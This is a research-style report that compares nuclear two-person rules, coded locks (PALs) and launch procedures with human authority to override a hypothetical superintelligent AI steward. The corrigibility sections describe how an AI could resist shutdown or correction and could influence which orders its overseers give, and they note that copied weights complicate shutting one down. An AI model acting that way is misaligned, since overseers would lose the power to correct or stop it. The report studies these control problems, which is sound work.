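# Nuclear two-person rules, coded locks and pre-delegation as precedents for authority to override AI

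## What is being compared?

Nuclear command and control is the system of laws, procedures, equipment and trained people through which a state decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, carries out that decision, and stops anyone else from using them. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons (Dumbacher, *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*), and each has had to decide who may authorize their use. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) lists the five functions that US doctrine assigns to the system: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. A large communications network links the separate functions of deciding and carrying out the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates of 250 individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

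People who study advanced artificial intelligence face a similar but newer problem. If a society entrusted a very capable AI with running or protecting some part of its affairs, someone would need the recognised power to correct that AI or end its role, even if this went against what the AI was doing. This report calls that power override authority. Nobody has built an AI of this kind, so there is no experience of overriding one. The nuclear states, however, have spent some eighty years guarding a power that must work when the right person calls on it, and for no one else.

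### The always/never dilemma

In *Guarding the guardians*, a history of US policy on who keeps nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver called the central difficulty of controlling them the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Measures that help meet one demand tend to make the other harder to meet.

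Both demands follow from what the weapons are for. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver's (2017) statement to the US Senate, starts with deterrence. An adversary that believes a surprise attack could leave the US arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike first and early in any crisis. The United States therefore spends heavily on communications that can survive an attack, and it trains every level of command to offer the president a workable option in the worst conditions. But a single detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilisation, so there are many safeguards. Sensors block a detonation unless the warhead has gone through the physical sequence of a real delivery, including the expected spin and change of altitude. Launch crews check that an order is authentic. Some weapons have coded locks, known as permissive action links, which prevent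 arming until someone enters the right code.

Feaver's example of the conflict is pre-delegation, in which leaders give subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. An enemy can then no longer count on preventing a nuclear response by killing the national leadership, but there is a greater risk that an officer fires without authorisation or in the confusion of battle. Safeguards can create the opposite risk, because a control that blocks a thief may also block a legitimate order. Feaver warned against designs that would make the system "fail impotent" when it was meant to fail safe.

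In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, wrote that political leaders had asked the US military commands to do the impossible. The commands had to be ready to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at any time, even after absorbing a nuclear attack, and never have a serious accident. Sagan thought they had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He blamed the failures on the limits of organisations in general, not on incompetent people. Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

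Feaver's analysis of nuclear control bears on any system of keys and permissions. He divided control into hardware (such as a lock), software (the rules, including those on who receives the codes) and "wetware" (the people who apply the rules). In his account, the people matter most and the hardware least. When senior commanders tighten their control so far that units struggle to do their jobs, the units find workarounds, which the commanders may not know about or fully understand. Feaver called this the paradox of control. He also argued that no fixed balance between always and never is right, because the balance depends on technology and on the adversaries of the day.

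### Authority, codes, custody and execution

Popular accounts tend to say the president has "the nuclear codes", a phrase that combines four things the US system mostly assigns to different people.

**Authority** is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone holds it, which is known as sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement or that of Congress. In a 2021 memorandum, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's principal military adviser, described himself as in the "chain of communication" for a launch but outside the "chain of command". He could advise the president and help to confirm an order, but the order did not depend on his consent.

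**Codes** are credentials that either prove a person's identity or unlock a weapon. The president's code identifies him. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the card that carries it, nicknamed the "biscuit", and how Ronald Reagan's was lost after he was shot in 1981. Hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card still in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered it from a hospital trash can. Reagan kept his right to order a strike while the card was missing, and a stranger who found it would not have gained that right.

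**Custody** is physical possession of the weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) shows how fully it can be separated from the other three. The manual covers US weapons that allied NATO forces would deliver in war. The allied unit has the means of delivery, and a separate US unit keeps the weapon. Senior NATO commanders send the allied unit authority for the mission, while US commanders send the US unit authority to transfer and release the weapon. The US unit hands over the weapon only when a valid order has arrived by both routes. The manual uses the term "use control" for all such measures, which cover weapon design, procedure, security and safety rules. They permit authorised use and prevent or delay any other use.

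**Execution** is the ability to make the weapon go off. Narang argues in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* that every nuclear state gives its forces this ability at some point, whether or not it also gives them the authority. A commander may then be able to fire a weapon without the authority to do so. A president whose communications have failed would still have the authority to order a strike but no way to make it happen.

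### One launch order in outline

The four come together when the United States reacts to signs of an incoming attack. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches and pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. If the officers there are confident enough in the warning, they bring senior officials, and eventually the president, into an emergency conference. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness". A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that to take in the information and decide.

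According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal decision conference as soon as the president wants to discuss nuclear options. The president can choose from a book of prepared strikes, which a military aide keeps nearby at all times in a briefcase known as the "football", ask planners for a new option if there is time, or do nothing. The process up to this point concerns authority.

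The president then reads out the code on the biscuit to prove his identity. The command centre turns his order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Sending it could take as little as a minute.

In this example, the crews who receive the message already have custody of the weapons. They open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. Five crews of two officers each are responsible for a squadron of fifty land-based missiles. Each crew enters the number of the strike plan, unlocks the missiles with the codes it has just received, and turns its keys at the appointed time. Each crew's key turn counts as one vote, and two votes are enough to launch. Land-based missiles could leave within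 two minutes of the order's arrival. A submarine launch reportedly takes about fifteen minutes and four people, including the captain. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

The president's card cannot unlock a weapon, and the crews stationed beside the missiles do not have the unlock codes until an order comes. This separation serves the "never" side of the dilemma, while the short message and the crews' constant readiness serve the "always" side. The crews' checks confirm that an order came from the president, but not that he should have given it.

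### The steward and the power to override it

Here, a superintelligent steward is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than people, that people have entrusted with running or protecting civilisation. The closest counterpart in the governance literature is what Rost (2026) calls bounded superintelligent authority in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He specifies an AI that far exceeds any human or human institution across many fields that matter to government. A constitution limits it to a stated domain, such as monitoring threats to human survival or verifying compliance with treaties, and national, regional and local governments keep everything else. Human institutions can "constrain, suspend, replace, or dissolve" the role, and the arrangement must be renewed periodically.

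Rost does not claim that such an arrangement is feasible or desirable, and he does not propose a way to build one. He assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, since he thinks governance questions are moot otherwise. The steward in the broader sense might have a much wider remit than Rost's version, which would worsen every difficulty he identifies.

Correcting a steward means changing its goals, instructions or powers. With today's AI models, the nearest equivalents are retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions, or withdrawing its access to tools and data. Dissolving a steward means ending its role for good. Switching off a running system would not be enough, because a model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can start the model again. Dissolution also leaves the steward's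 work undone. Rost requires any proposal to show that the rest of government could function if the AI failed or its overseers had to deactivate it. A society that depended on a steward for, say, its food supply might have the right to dissolve it but be unable to do so safely.

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by its rightful overseers and does not work against them. The usual source for the idea is a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which defines a corrigible AI as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite incentives to resist. Those incentives don't depend on malice, because a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or changes its goal. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023)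 also requires the AI to follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, which matters a good deal for a steward. An AI that arranged which orders it would receive and then obeyed them all would not be corrigible in this sense.

Corrigibility is a property of the AI, while override authority is a right that people hold, and either can exist without the other. Rost makes the related argument that an override mechanism on paper is insufficient if the people entitled to use it lack the practical capacity to do so. In the nuclear terms above, they would have authority without execution.

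Corrigibility also leaves open who the overseer should be. The 2015 definition refers to the AI's creators, which suits a laboratory and its experimental model but could put a private company in charge of a steward of civilisation. The danger is that an AI which accepts correction will accept bad correction too. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper that favours corrigible AI, concedes that corrigibility would let someone turn an AI from broadly beneficial goals to private ones. It recommends deciding carefully which channels carry changes, who may use them, and which changes they may make. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes corrigibility as "a technology for creating control", which usurpers could use as well as rightful governments. Rost answers that identifiable human institutions must hold the power to override or dissolve, and that using it must not require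 abilities beyond theirs.

Once an overseer is named, the always/never dilemma also applies to AI. Correction should always work for the rightful overseers and never for a thief, a faction or a hostile state. The table compares the four parts of a nuclear launch with their nearest AI equivalents.

| | US nuclear weapon | Superintelligent steward (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: who decides? | The president alone | Whoever holds override authority, which nobody has yet assigned |
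| Codes: who holds the credentials? | The president carries an identifying code; unlock codes reach the crews with the order | Whoever holds the keys or passwords that mark a correction as genuine |
| Custody: who holds the hardware? | The military units that keep the weapons | Whoever runs the computers and stores the model weights |
| Execution: who carries out the change? | Launch crews | Engineers who retrain, restrict or shut down the AI, perhaps with the AI's own cooperation |

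The steward is a proposal, and the comparison may succeed on some rows and fail on others. The two cases look alike on authority, since both involve deciding which people or institutions should have the last word. The comparison is more doubtful on custody, because a warhead is a single object that a unit can guard and count, while weights are data that someone can copy. The two differ most on execution, because a missile has no stake in whether the crew turns its keys, while a steward might have a stake in whether the engineers succeed.

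## What does the two-person rule prevent?

The officers who turned the launch keys in the earlier example worked in pairs, under a rule that covers almost everything the US military does with a nuclear weapon, from replacing a part to firing it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. They must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step and understand the task's safety and security requirements. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, a similar rule for people who work on nuclear explosives, also requires each person to have technical knowledge and be positioned where they can notice a mistake.

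Under the two-person rule in the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), both people must have passed a reliability screening, completed safety training and been assigned the task. Both must also be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a pair, and a guard who controls entry to an area cannot count as the partner of someone inside it. A visitor who does not qualify needs an escort of two people who do.

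The Air Force calls the places where the rule applies "no-lone zones." Under the 2013 instruction, a violation occurs when a lone person in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon or a critical component, whether or not the person touches anything. A technician who briefly disappears from view commits no violation if nothing within reach could affect the weapon. The members of a pair must also stop a wrong act immediately and report it.

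Other rules limit what a pair may know. "Sigma 14" access covers information on how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards, and a Department of Defense directive bars people who have it from any pair that could reach a weapon. The Air Force's missile rules also forbid any individual, courier team or installation team to have a combination of codes that reveals everything needed to launch. The ban on teams suggests that the Air Force expected that a pair might misuse codes together.

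### From the order to the missile

The Minuteman III, the land-based nuclear missile that the United States now deploys, stands in an unmanned silo miles from the officers who control it. A squadron's five crews work in separate underground launch centres, and each crew can send its launch command to any number of the squadron's missiles.

Both officers in a centre must authenticate an order before they send any command to a missile. They then unlock, or enable, the missiles. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, Wiese quotes a code controller who compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol. Once enabled, the missile will respond to a launch command.

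The key turn comes next. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a Cold War centre where the two launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. Since the 1990s the officers have sat side by side at a single console, and the Air Force has relied on a launch needing more hands than one person has. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, an enthusiast's history of the equipment, the launch switch works only if the crew operates three other switches at the same moment, which takes four hands.

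The key turn counts as one of the two votes a launch needs. The other can come from another centre in the squadron or from an airborne command post. So a launch takes four officers in two separate places, according to PBS NewsHour's *Who's at the trigger when the president calls a nuclear strike*.

Crews can also send a command that inhibits a launch. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor each silo and inhibit its missile. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must start to inhibit the launch immediately. If one centre could launch a missile and no other centre could stop it, the rules require someone to lock the missile's safety switch by hand or install safing pins. If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its launch panel normally carries only the inhibit code.

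A lone vote, however, starts a timer, and the missile can launch when the timer runs out unless another crew has inhibited it. The 2023 U.S. Air Force rules set a minimum delay of 30 minutes so that other crews have time to notice a single launch command and stop it. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) gave the delay as several hours. The figures are compatible because 30 minutes is only the minimum, but the setting in use cannot be determined from either.

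The timer probably exists for a war in which an attack has destroyed four of a squadron's five centres and the surviving crew has a valid order. It also means that one crew's vote leads to a delayed launch unless another crew objects. Wiese quotes an Air Force officer who says one crew cannot launch by itself, but that is true only if other crews are connected, awake and ready to object. The unlock code is a stronger barrier because it arrives only with an order.

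A single crew cannot veto a launch either. If it refuses a valid order, the other crews can still proceed, and Wiese reports that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. Under the voting system, a rogue crew needs either a partner or a long period in which nobody objects.

### How submarines differ

A submarine has no neighbouring crew to cast a second vote or inhibit the first. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, retired Navy captain Mel Lyman described how a submarine's crew handles an order. Like a missile crew, the officers compare the message with a sealed authenticator, which they keep under two-person control. Before October 1997, if the codes matched and the message made sense in the circumstances, the captain announced the release of nuclear weapons over the loudspeakers. The executive officer, who is second in command, made a similar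 announcement on a separate telephone system. The weapons crew had to hear both before they complied.

More people then had to act. Elliott explains that the crew must bring the submarine to the right depth, attitude and speed, while the weapons officer controls a safe containing the firing trigger. In *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*, Sagalyn (2015) describes seeing a weapons officer hold the trigger, a black device like a joystick, during a drill aboard the USS Pennsylvania. The Navy argued for years that the number of people involved made a coded lock redundant.

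A commission that reviewed US nuclear safeguards after the Cold War still recommended a lock of some kind. Since 1 October 1997 the captain's key has been kept in a safe whose combination the crew does not know until they work it out from a value in the launch message. A team on shore sets the combination in two groups, each of which knows only half of it.

The new safe gave the captain a second proof that an order was real, because separate organisations produce the authenticator and the unlock value and deliver them by separate routes. Lyman stressed that the commission had examined and rejected fear of a rogue crew as a reason for the change. Elliott wrote in 2005 that a crew could in theory conspire to launch without any outside code. Lyman's account is the better guide to the period after 1997, because he managed a weapons safety programme and described the new safe in detail.

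Crews in a missile squadron are independent of one another because they work far apart, in different capsules. A submarine's officers live together under one captain, so the independent check has to come from outside, in the message the submarine receives.

### The arithmetic of a second key

Some simple numbers show how much a second person can add. They are illustrative, not estimates of how often real officers misbehave. Suppose that in a given situation each officer would act wrongly with probability 1 in 1,000. If the officers are independent, meaning that one officer's wrongdoing makes the other's no more likely, the probability that both act wrongly is

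1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Both officers may also act wrongly for the same reason, such as a forged order that would deceive either of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If 5% of wrongful acts have such a shared cause, the probability that it makes both officers act wrongly is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 5 in 100,000. The other 95% of wrongful acts remain independent and add (0.95/1,000)², which is slightly less than 1 in 1,000,000. The total is about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times the probability if all wrongful acts were independent.

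A third or fourth key holder would not reduce the risk from a shared cause if that cause affected them too. To get that risk down to one in a million, no more than 1 in 1,000 wrongful acts could have a shared cause, which is a demanding standard for people who have the same training, commanders and sources of information.

The second key also makes a valid order more likely to fail. If each officer independently fails to act on a valid order 2% of the time, the pair fails about 4% of the time (1 − 0.98 × 0.98). The cause can be trivial. A forgotten combination delayed a mock launch in a training exercise that PBS NewsHour reported on.

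Squadron voting recovers most of that loss, because any two of the five crews can launch. If each crew independently fails 3.96% of the time, the squadron fails only when at least four crews do, which happens about once in 84,000 orders. Ten different pairs of crews could launch wrongly together, but if the crews are fully independent, the chance that any pair does so is still tiny. The table leaves out inhibit commands and the one-vote timer.

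| Arrangement | Wrongful launch | Failure to carry out a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Two officers, both needed, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4% |
| Two officers, 5% of wrongful acts from a shared cause | about 5 in 100,000 | about 4% |
| Any two of five crews, all officers independent | about 1 in 100 billion | about 1 in 84,000 |
| Any two of five crews, 5% of wrongful acts from a cause that reaches everyone | about 5 in 100,000 | about 1 in 84,000 |

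The ten officers in the last row protect against wrongful launch no better than two do. The right-hand column is similarly optimistic because it assumes that crews fail separately, but a broken communications link could silence several at once.

The same calculation would apply to two officials who jointly held override authority over an AI. If both relied on the same briefing, or the same employer could dismiss them both, requiring the second official's consent would add much less protection than if they decided independently.

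### Lapses on the record

For years the second officer was often asleep, according to Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command. He wrote that sleeping on alert plainly violated the two-person rule and that the Air Force tolerated it. With one officer asleep, the other was effectively alone. The claim that the Air Force tolerated this rests on the word of Blair, who was a persistent critic of the service. The official history he quotes does confirm that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, modified the launch centres in 1977 so that one officer could sleep. The modification replaced panels that Blair says were always set to eight zeros with ones that needed an unlock code from outside.

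One officer may still sleep on duty, but the Air Force requires both to stay awake in certain conditions, including an open container of authenticators, a suspected compromise of the codes, a broken seal on the launch equipment, an unsecured blast door, and most visits by outsiders. The seals partly make up for having only one officer awake. A pair inspects them at each crew change, and a broken seal may mean that someone tampered with a panel while nobody else was watching.

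Crews also broke these conditions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, which cites the Associated Press, launch officers deliberately left the blast door open while one of them slept, at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in April 2013 and at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana that May. If an intruder had come through the open door, only one officer in the capsule would have been awake to respond. The Air Force punished the commander and the deputy in each case.

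The best-known failure happened even though enough people were present. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber that was to take them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight, flew to Barksdale the next day, and waited there for hours before airmen noticed the mistake. The warheads spent about 36 hours without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, and nobody reported them missing.

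The airmen who took the missiles out of storage, those who moved them and the crew who flew them should all have checked the warheads. One member of the flight crew did look, but only at the side of the aircraft with the dummies. Each group could assume that an earlier one had checked, and the false belief that all the missiles were dummies passed from one group to the next. Everyone believed it, so nobody enforced the two-person rule around the missiles for the rest of the journey.

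The cheating at Malmstrom raised doubts about whether officers who were present and awake were competent enough to satisfy the rule. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers there had cheated on a monthly proficiency test, some by texting answers to each other. It first implicated 34 officers. By the end of the month it had implicated 92, nearly half of the base's launch officers, including some who had known about the cheating and failed to report it. If the Air Force had paired its officers at random, both members of roughly a quarter of the crews would have been under suspicion.

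Air Force leaders maintained that the missiles had remained safe, and blamed a culture in which officers felt they needed perfect scores to be promoted. Cheating on a test does not prove that an officer would miss a wrong act in a launch centre. But the pressure for perfect scores affected both members of a crew, so it was a common cause in the sense of the arithmetic above. The officers who kept quiet about the test cheating had also failed to challenge a colleague's wrongdoing, which the second person in a launch centre is there to do.

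The Air Force also files "Dull Sword" reports on nuclear safety deficiencies that fall short of an accident or a serious incident. The Minot flight was in a more serious category, "Bent Spear". Blair (2015) cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 Dull Sword reports for 2009 to 2013, about 300 a year. They covered mechanical failures of weapons and handling equipment, security lapses, and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional.

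That total is not a count of two-person violations, because a report of faulty handling equipment counts the same as a report of a deliberate breach. A high number may also reflect diligent reporting. The list does show that some people with access to nuclear weapons knowingly broke the safety rules in those years, but it omits cases that both members of a pair chose not to report.

### Who the rule restrains

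The two-person rule works best against one person acting alone and does much less against two people acting together. Elliott, summarising earlier work by Blair, described how conspiring officers in the right positions could help steal, sabotage or launch a weapon. A crew might also have sent false launch requests that looked genuine, or that spoiled the whole stock of authentication codes and put the missiles out of use for a time. Elliott added that up to eight visitors could once enter a launch centre with only two officers on duty to control them, though the Air Force had since tightened security.

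The second person must also be willing to refuse. One of the two officers in a capsule commands the other, so a deputy who sees a wrong act may have to defy a superior. The Air Force selects and trains its crews mainly to obey launch orders. Wiese reports that its reliability screening aims to remove both people who might launch without an order and people less likely to turn their keys when ordered. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) recalled that he and his fellow trainees signed documents professing unreserved willingness to launch. A typical launch officer then rehearsed launching hundreds of times over several years.

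This training helps with the "always" side of the dilemma, but it also makes both officers likely to respond to the same message in the same way. They have about two minutes to act, which leaves little time to do anything else.

The order itself is the largest common cause, because every crew in a squadron receives the same message and checks it against the same kind of sealed code. Blair explained in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that if the codes match, the crews assume the order came from the president. But the Pentagon's war room and the alternate command centres hold those codes, not the president. Blair wrote in 2020 that officers like him would not have known whether the president had approved an order or it came from an unauthorised source.

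An error higher up could reach every crew in the same way. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) wrote that he knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He gave no date and did not say whether the message would have passed the crews' checks, so the incident shows how a shared error can enter the system, but not that a launch was close.

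Submarines have one further check. According to Blair's 2018 article, they would surface to confirm an order that arrived without any earlier increase in alert. This lets the crew check again that the order is genuine, but gives them no more say than a Minuteman crew has in whether it is wise. The two-person rule constrains only the people who carry out the president's order.

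## How do coded locks work, and were they used?

The two-person rule assumes that both people answer to the same government. In 1960, some US nuclear bombs in Europe were mounted on allied aircraft with allied pilots, and the lone American guard could do little if a pilot decided to take off. The coded lock, or permissive action link (PAL), was developed in response. It is built into the weapon, so restraint depends less on the people around it.

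### The lone sentry

In late 1960, members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as a consultant. At one base they saw an allied aircraft on alert, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and working US nuclear weapons aboard. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked how he would stop the pilot from taking off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

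The computer scientist Steven Bellovin includes the story in his survey of the public record on coded locks, which is on Columbia University's website. According to the account he quotes, the details are hazy, including whether the aircraft was German or Turkish. Gizmodo's version, which has West German aircraft, comes from Agnew's recollection years later.

A document from the time confirms the situation but doesn't record the conversation. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* covers a 1961 briefing for Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described a base where two armed fighter-bombers stood ready to leave within five minutes. One American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room, and one American serviceman stood inside the fence with the aircraft.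 Wiesner said the arrangement broke the law, which required the United States to keep possession of its weapons. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official, added that a congressman had found the US "key" to one system hanging on a control-room wall.

The allies had physical possession of the weapons in practice, although on paper the Americans did. At a secret session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, called this "token custody". He worried about allied governments that were unstable or had Communists in their ranks, and about what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". Gunmen had recently fired on French president Charles de Gaulle's car, and Holifield did not know who might come to power in France after him.

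Agnew had suggested an electronic lock during the tour, with a master control that Americans would hold. A Los Alamos memorandum of January 1961, which Bellovin quotes, describes the prototype. A small decoder would sit deep inside the weapon, where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart, and a cable would connect it to a socket near the surface. The decoder would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the right signal.

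### Kennedy's order

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It committed the US government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons under NATO commands in Europe, whether allied or American forces would use them.

Wiesner's covering analysis set out four things a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

1. stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon;
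2. satisfy the legal and political requirement that the United States control its weapons;
3. stop American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing procedures already met part of the first aim. The fourth could not be met until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

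Wiesner also priced five programmes. The narrowest, covering Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, would cost $2.9 million and finish in June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. A commentary by the National Security Archive, a research institute, suggests that Kennedy may have rejected the narrowest option because it treated the allies unequally (reprinted by OpEdNews as *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*).

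Coded locks were therefore first meant to give control over the allies, but by June 1962 that was no longer their only purpose. The committee that had asked for the locks thought Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's supreme commander, that its members had wanted locks used "in a discriminatory way", to prevent seizure and sabotage on allied territory. They saw no need to lock weapons on American ships.

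Wiesner also wrote in his paper that commanders at any level could hold the numbers that opened the locks, and that in an emergency the American officer guarding a weapon could hold them himself. He noted that this would return the weapons to the readiness, and the level of control, that they had before the locks. The Pentagon could therefore accept the locks without deciding how much control to give up, because that depended on who received the numbers.

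### What the lock does

A thief can defeat a lock by finding the code or by making the weapon work without it. Designers soon realised that bypassing the lock was the greater danger. The earliest PALs sat on a weapon's electrical circuits, where a skilled person might have wired around them, so later designers buried the lock deep inside the weapon. Some recent designs also surround the lock or the whole weapon with a protective skin, and penetrating it damages the weapon beyond use.

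From 1961, engineers at Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, worked on a system that would disable the weapon if someone interfered with it, instead of trying to build an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that the idea worked. In later PALs, an attempted bypass or too many wrong codes leaves the weapon inoperative until it goes back to the factory.

The table follows the categories in the Columbia University survey, which lists no category E. It also draws on a declassified US Department of Energy summary published by The President and the Bomb, an online archive of documents on presidential control of nuclear weapons.

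| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | three digits at first, later four or five | Blocks access to a part or breaks a circuit; two people can each know half the number |
| Category A | four digits (five in some sources) | For missiles such as the Pershing; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code |
| Category B | four digits | For bombs; works from the cockpit and lets the crew relock the weapon or change the code; later models limit wrong tries |
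| Category C | six digits | Limits wrong tries; may be only a later model of category B |
| Category D | six digits, with six valid codes | For later bombs, the Lance missile and some artillery shells; separate codes for groups of weapons, training and disabling |
| Category F | twelve digits | Apparently similar to category D |

Category D and F locks accept more than one code. Weapons in different places can share one code and differ in the others, so a single message can unlock a chosen group and leave the rest locked. A training code lets a crew rehearse the whole procedure and see a normal response while the weapon stays locked. Other codes disable the weapon. The survey quotes Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official, on "violent or nonviolent methods" of disabling weapons, and one of its sources suggests that some can also be disabled remotely.

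A limit on wrong tries matters more than a few extra digits. At ten seconds per attempt, a thief could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. If the lock allowed only ten attempts, his chance of success would fall to 1 in 1,000. With the same limit, a six-digit code would reduce it to 1 in 100,000, or 6 in 100,000 if any of six codes opened the lock. With twelve digits and one valid code, it would be 1 in 100 billion. The ten seconds and ten attempts are illustrative figures.

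These odds are for guessing the code and don't account for bypassing the lock. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that experts believed the protection against bypassing would defeat even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. That claim rests on the judgment of people with access to classified designs, and outsiders have had no way to test it.

Bellovin knew that PALs used cryptographic principles but concluded that nobody could determine from open sources how they work. One suggestion is that the code decrypts the timing data a weapon needs to detonate properly, but he found no evidence for it. He had guessed that the older locks cut the current to the detonators, but the 1961 Los Alamos memorandum, which he obtained later, showed that the prototype acted at an earlier stage, on the arming circuits. He also could not confirm a report about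 the "violent" way of disabling a warhead. His survey describes locks in service up to about 1987, so it is a poor guide to those in the newest weapons.

### Devices that people mistake for coded locks

PALs are locks, so they have to withstand a person who is trying to defeat them. Popular accounts often credit them with preventing accidents, but nuclear weapons have separate safety devices for that, which have to withstand fire, impact and stray electricity.

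The main accident-safety system puts the parts that can set off the warhead behind a barrier. Electrical power can get through only by way of switches called strong links, which respond to signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. One strong link needs a deliberate input from the operator, and the other needs the motion of a real flight. Each has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident, so designers use two to meet the required limit of one in a million. This calculation assumes that no single event defeats both links, just as the use of two launch officers assumes that no single event defeats both officers.

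Safety engineers also add weak links, parts that fail permanently in conditions such as a fire, so that the weapon becomes inoperable before the strong links fail. The signal that opens a strong link is usually unclassified, which suggests that designers do not rely on it to stop a thief.

The need for such devices was clear before PALs existed. In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Stern told Acheson that as one of them fell from the aircraft, lanyards pulled its safety devices into the armed position. According to Bellovin, the crash triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the bombs. The crew and the bomb were both American, so the accident had nothing to do with who was entitled to use the weapon.

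People also confuse PALs with coded locks on the aircraft or missile that carries a weapon. Crews of B-1 bombers on alert unlocked the PALs in the weapons before take-off, but a separate coded switch in the aircraft kept them from using the weapons until an authorisation code arrived. Land-based missiles have a similar system, which blocks the launch command but does not lock the warhead.

A code on the missile stops protecting a warhead once a thief removes the warhead, while a permissive action link (PAL) stays with it. For a launch crew, however, the two can have the same effect, because the crew cannot fire the missile without the code.

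### Why the military resisted

Lemnitzer, still chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in September 1962, told the committee that locks were useful in some areas, but he objected to extending them to weapons strictly in American hands. Communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, he said, and he did not want American forces to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. A badly designed lock could leave the forces "disarmed in effect".

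Holifield agreed that the danger was real. On their tour, the members had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The Pentagon was building better links, but several were not yet working. If a lock opens only when a distant headquarters sends a number, the weapon depends on the line to that headquarters. The officers who ran the system had good reason to worry about this "always" half of the dilemma.

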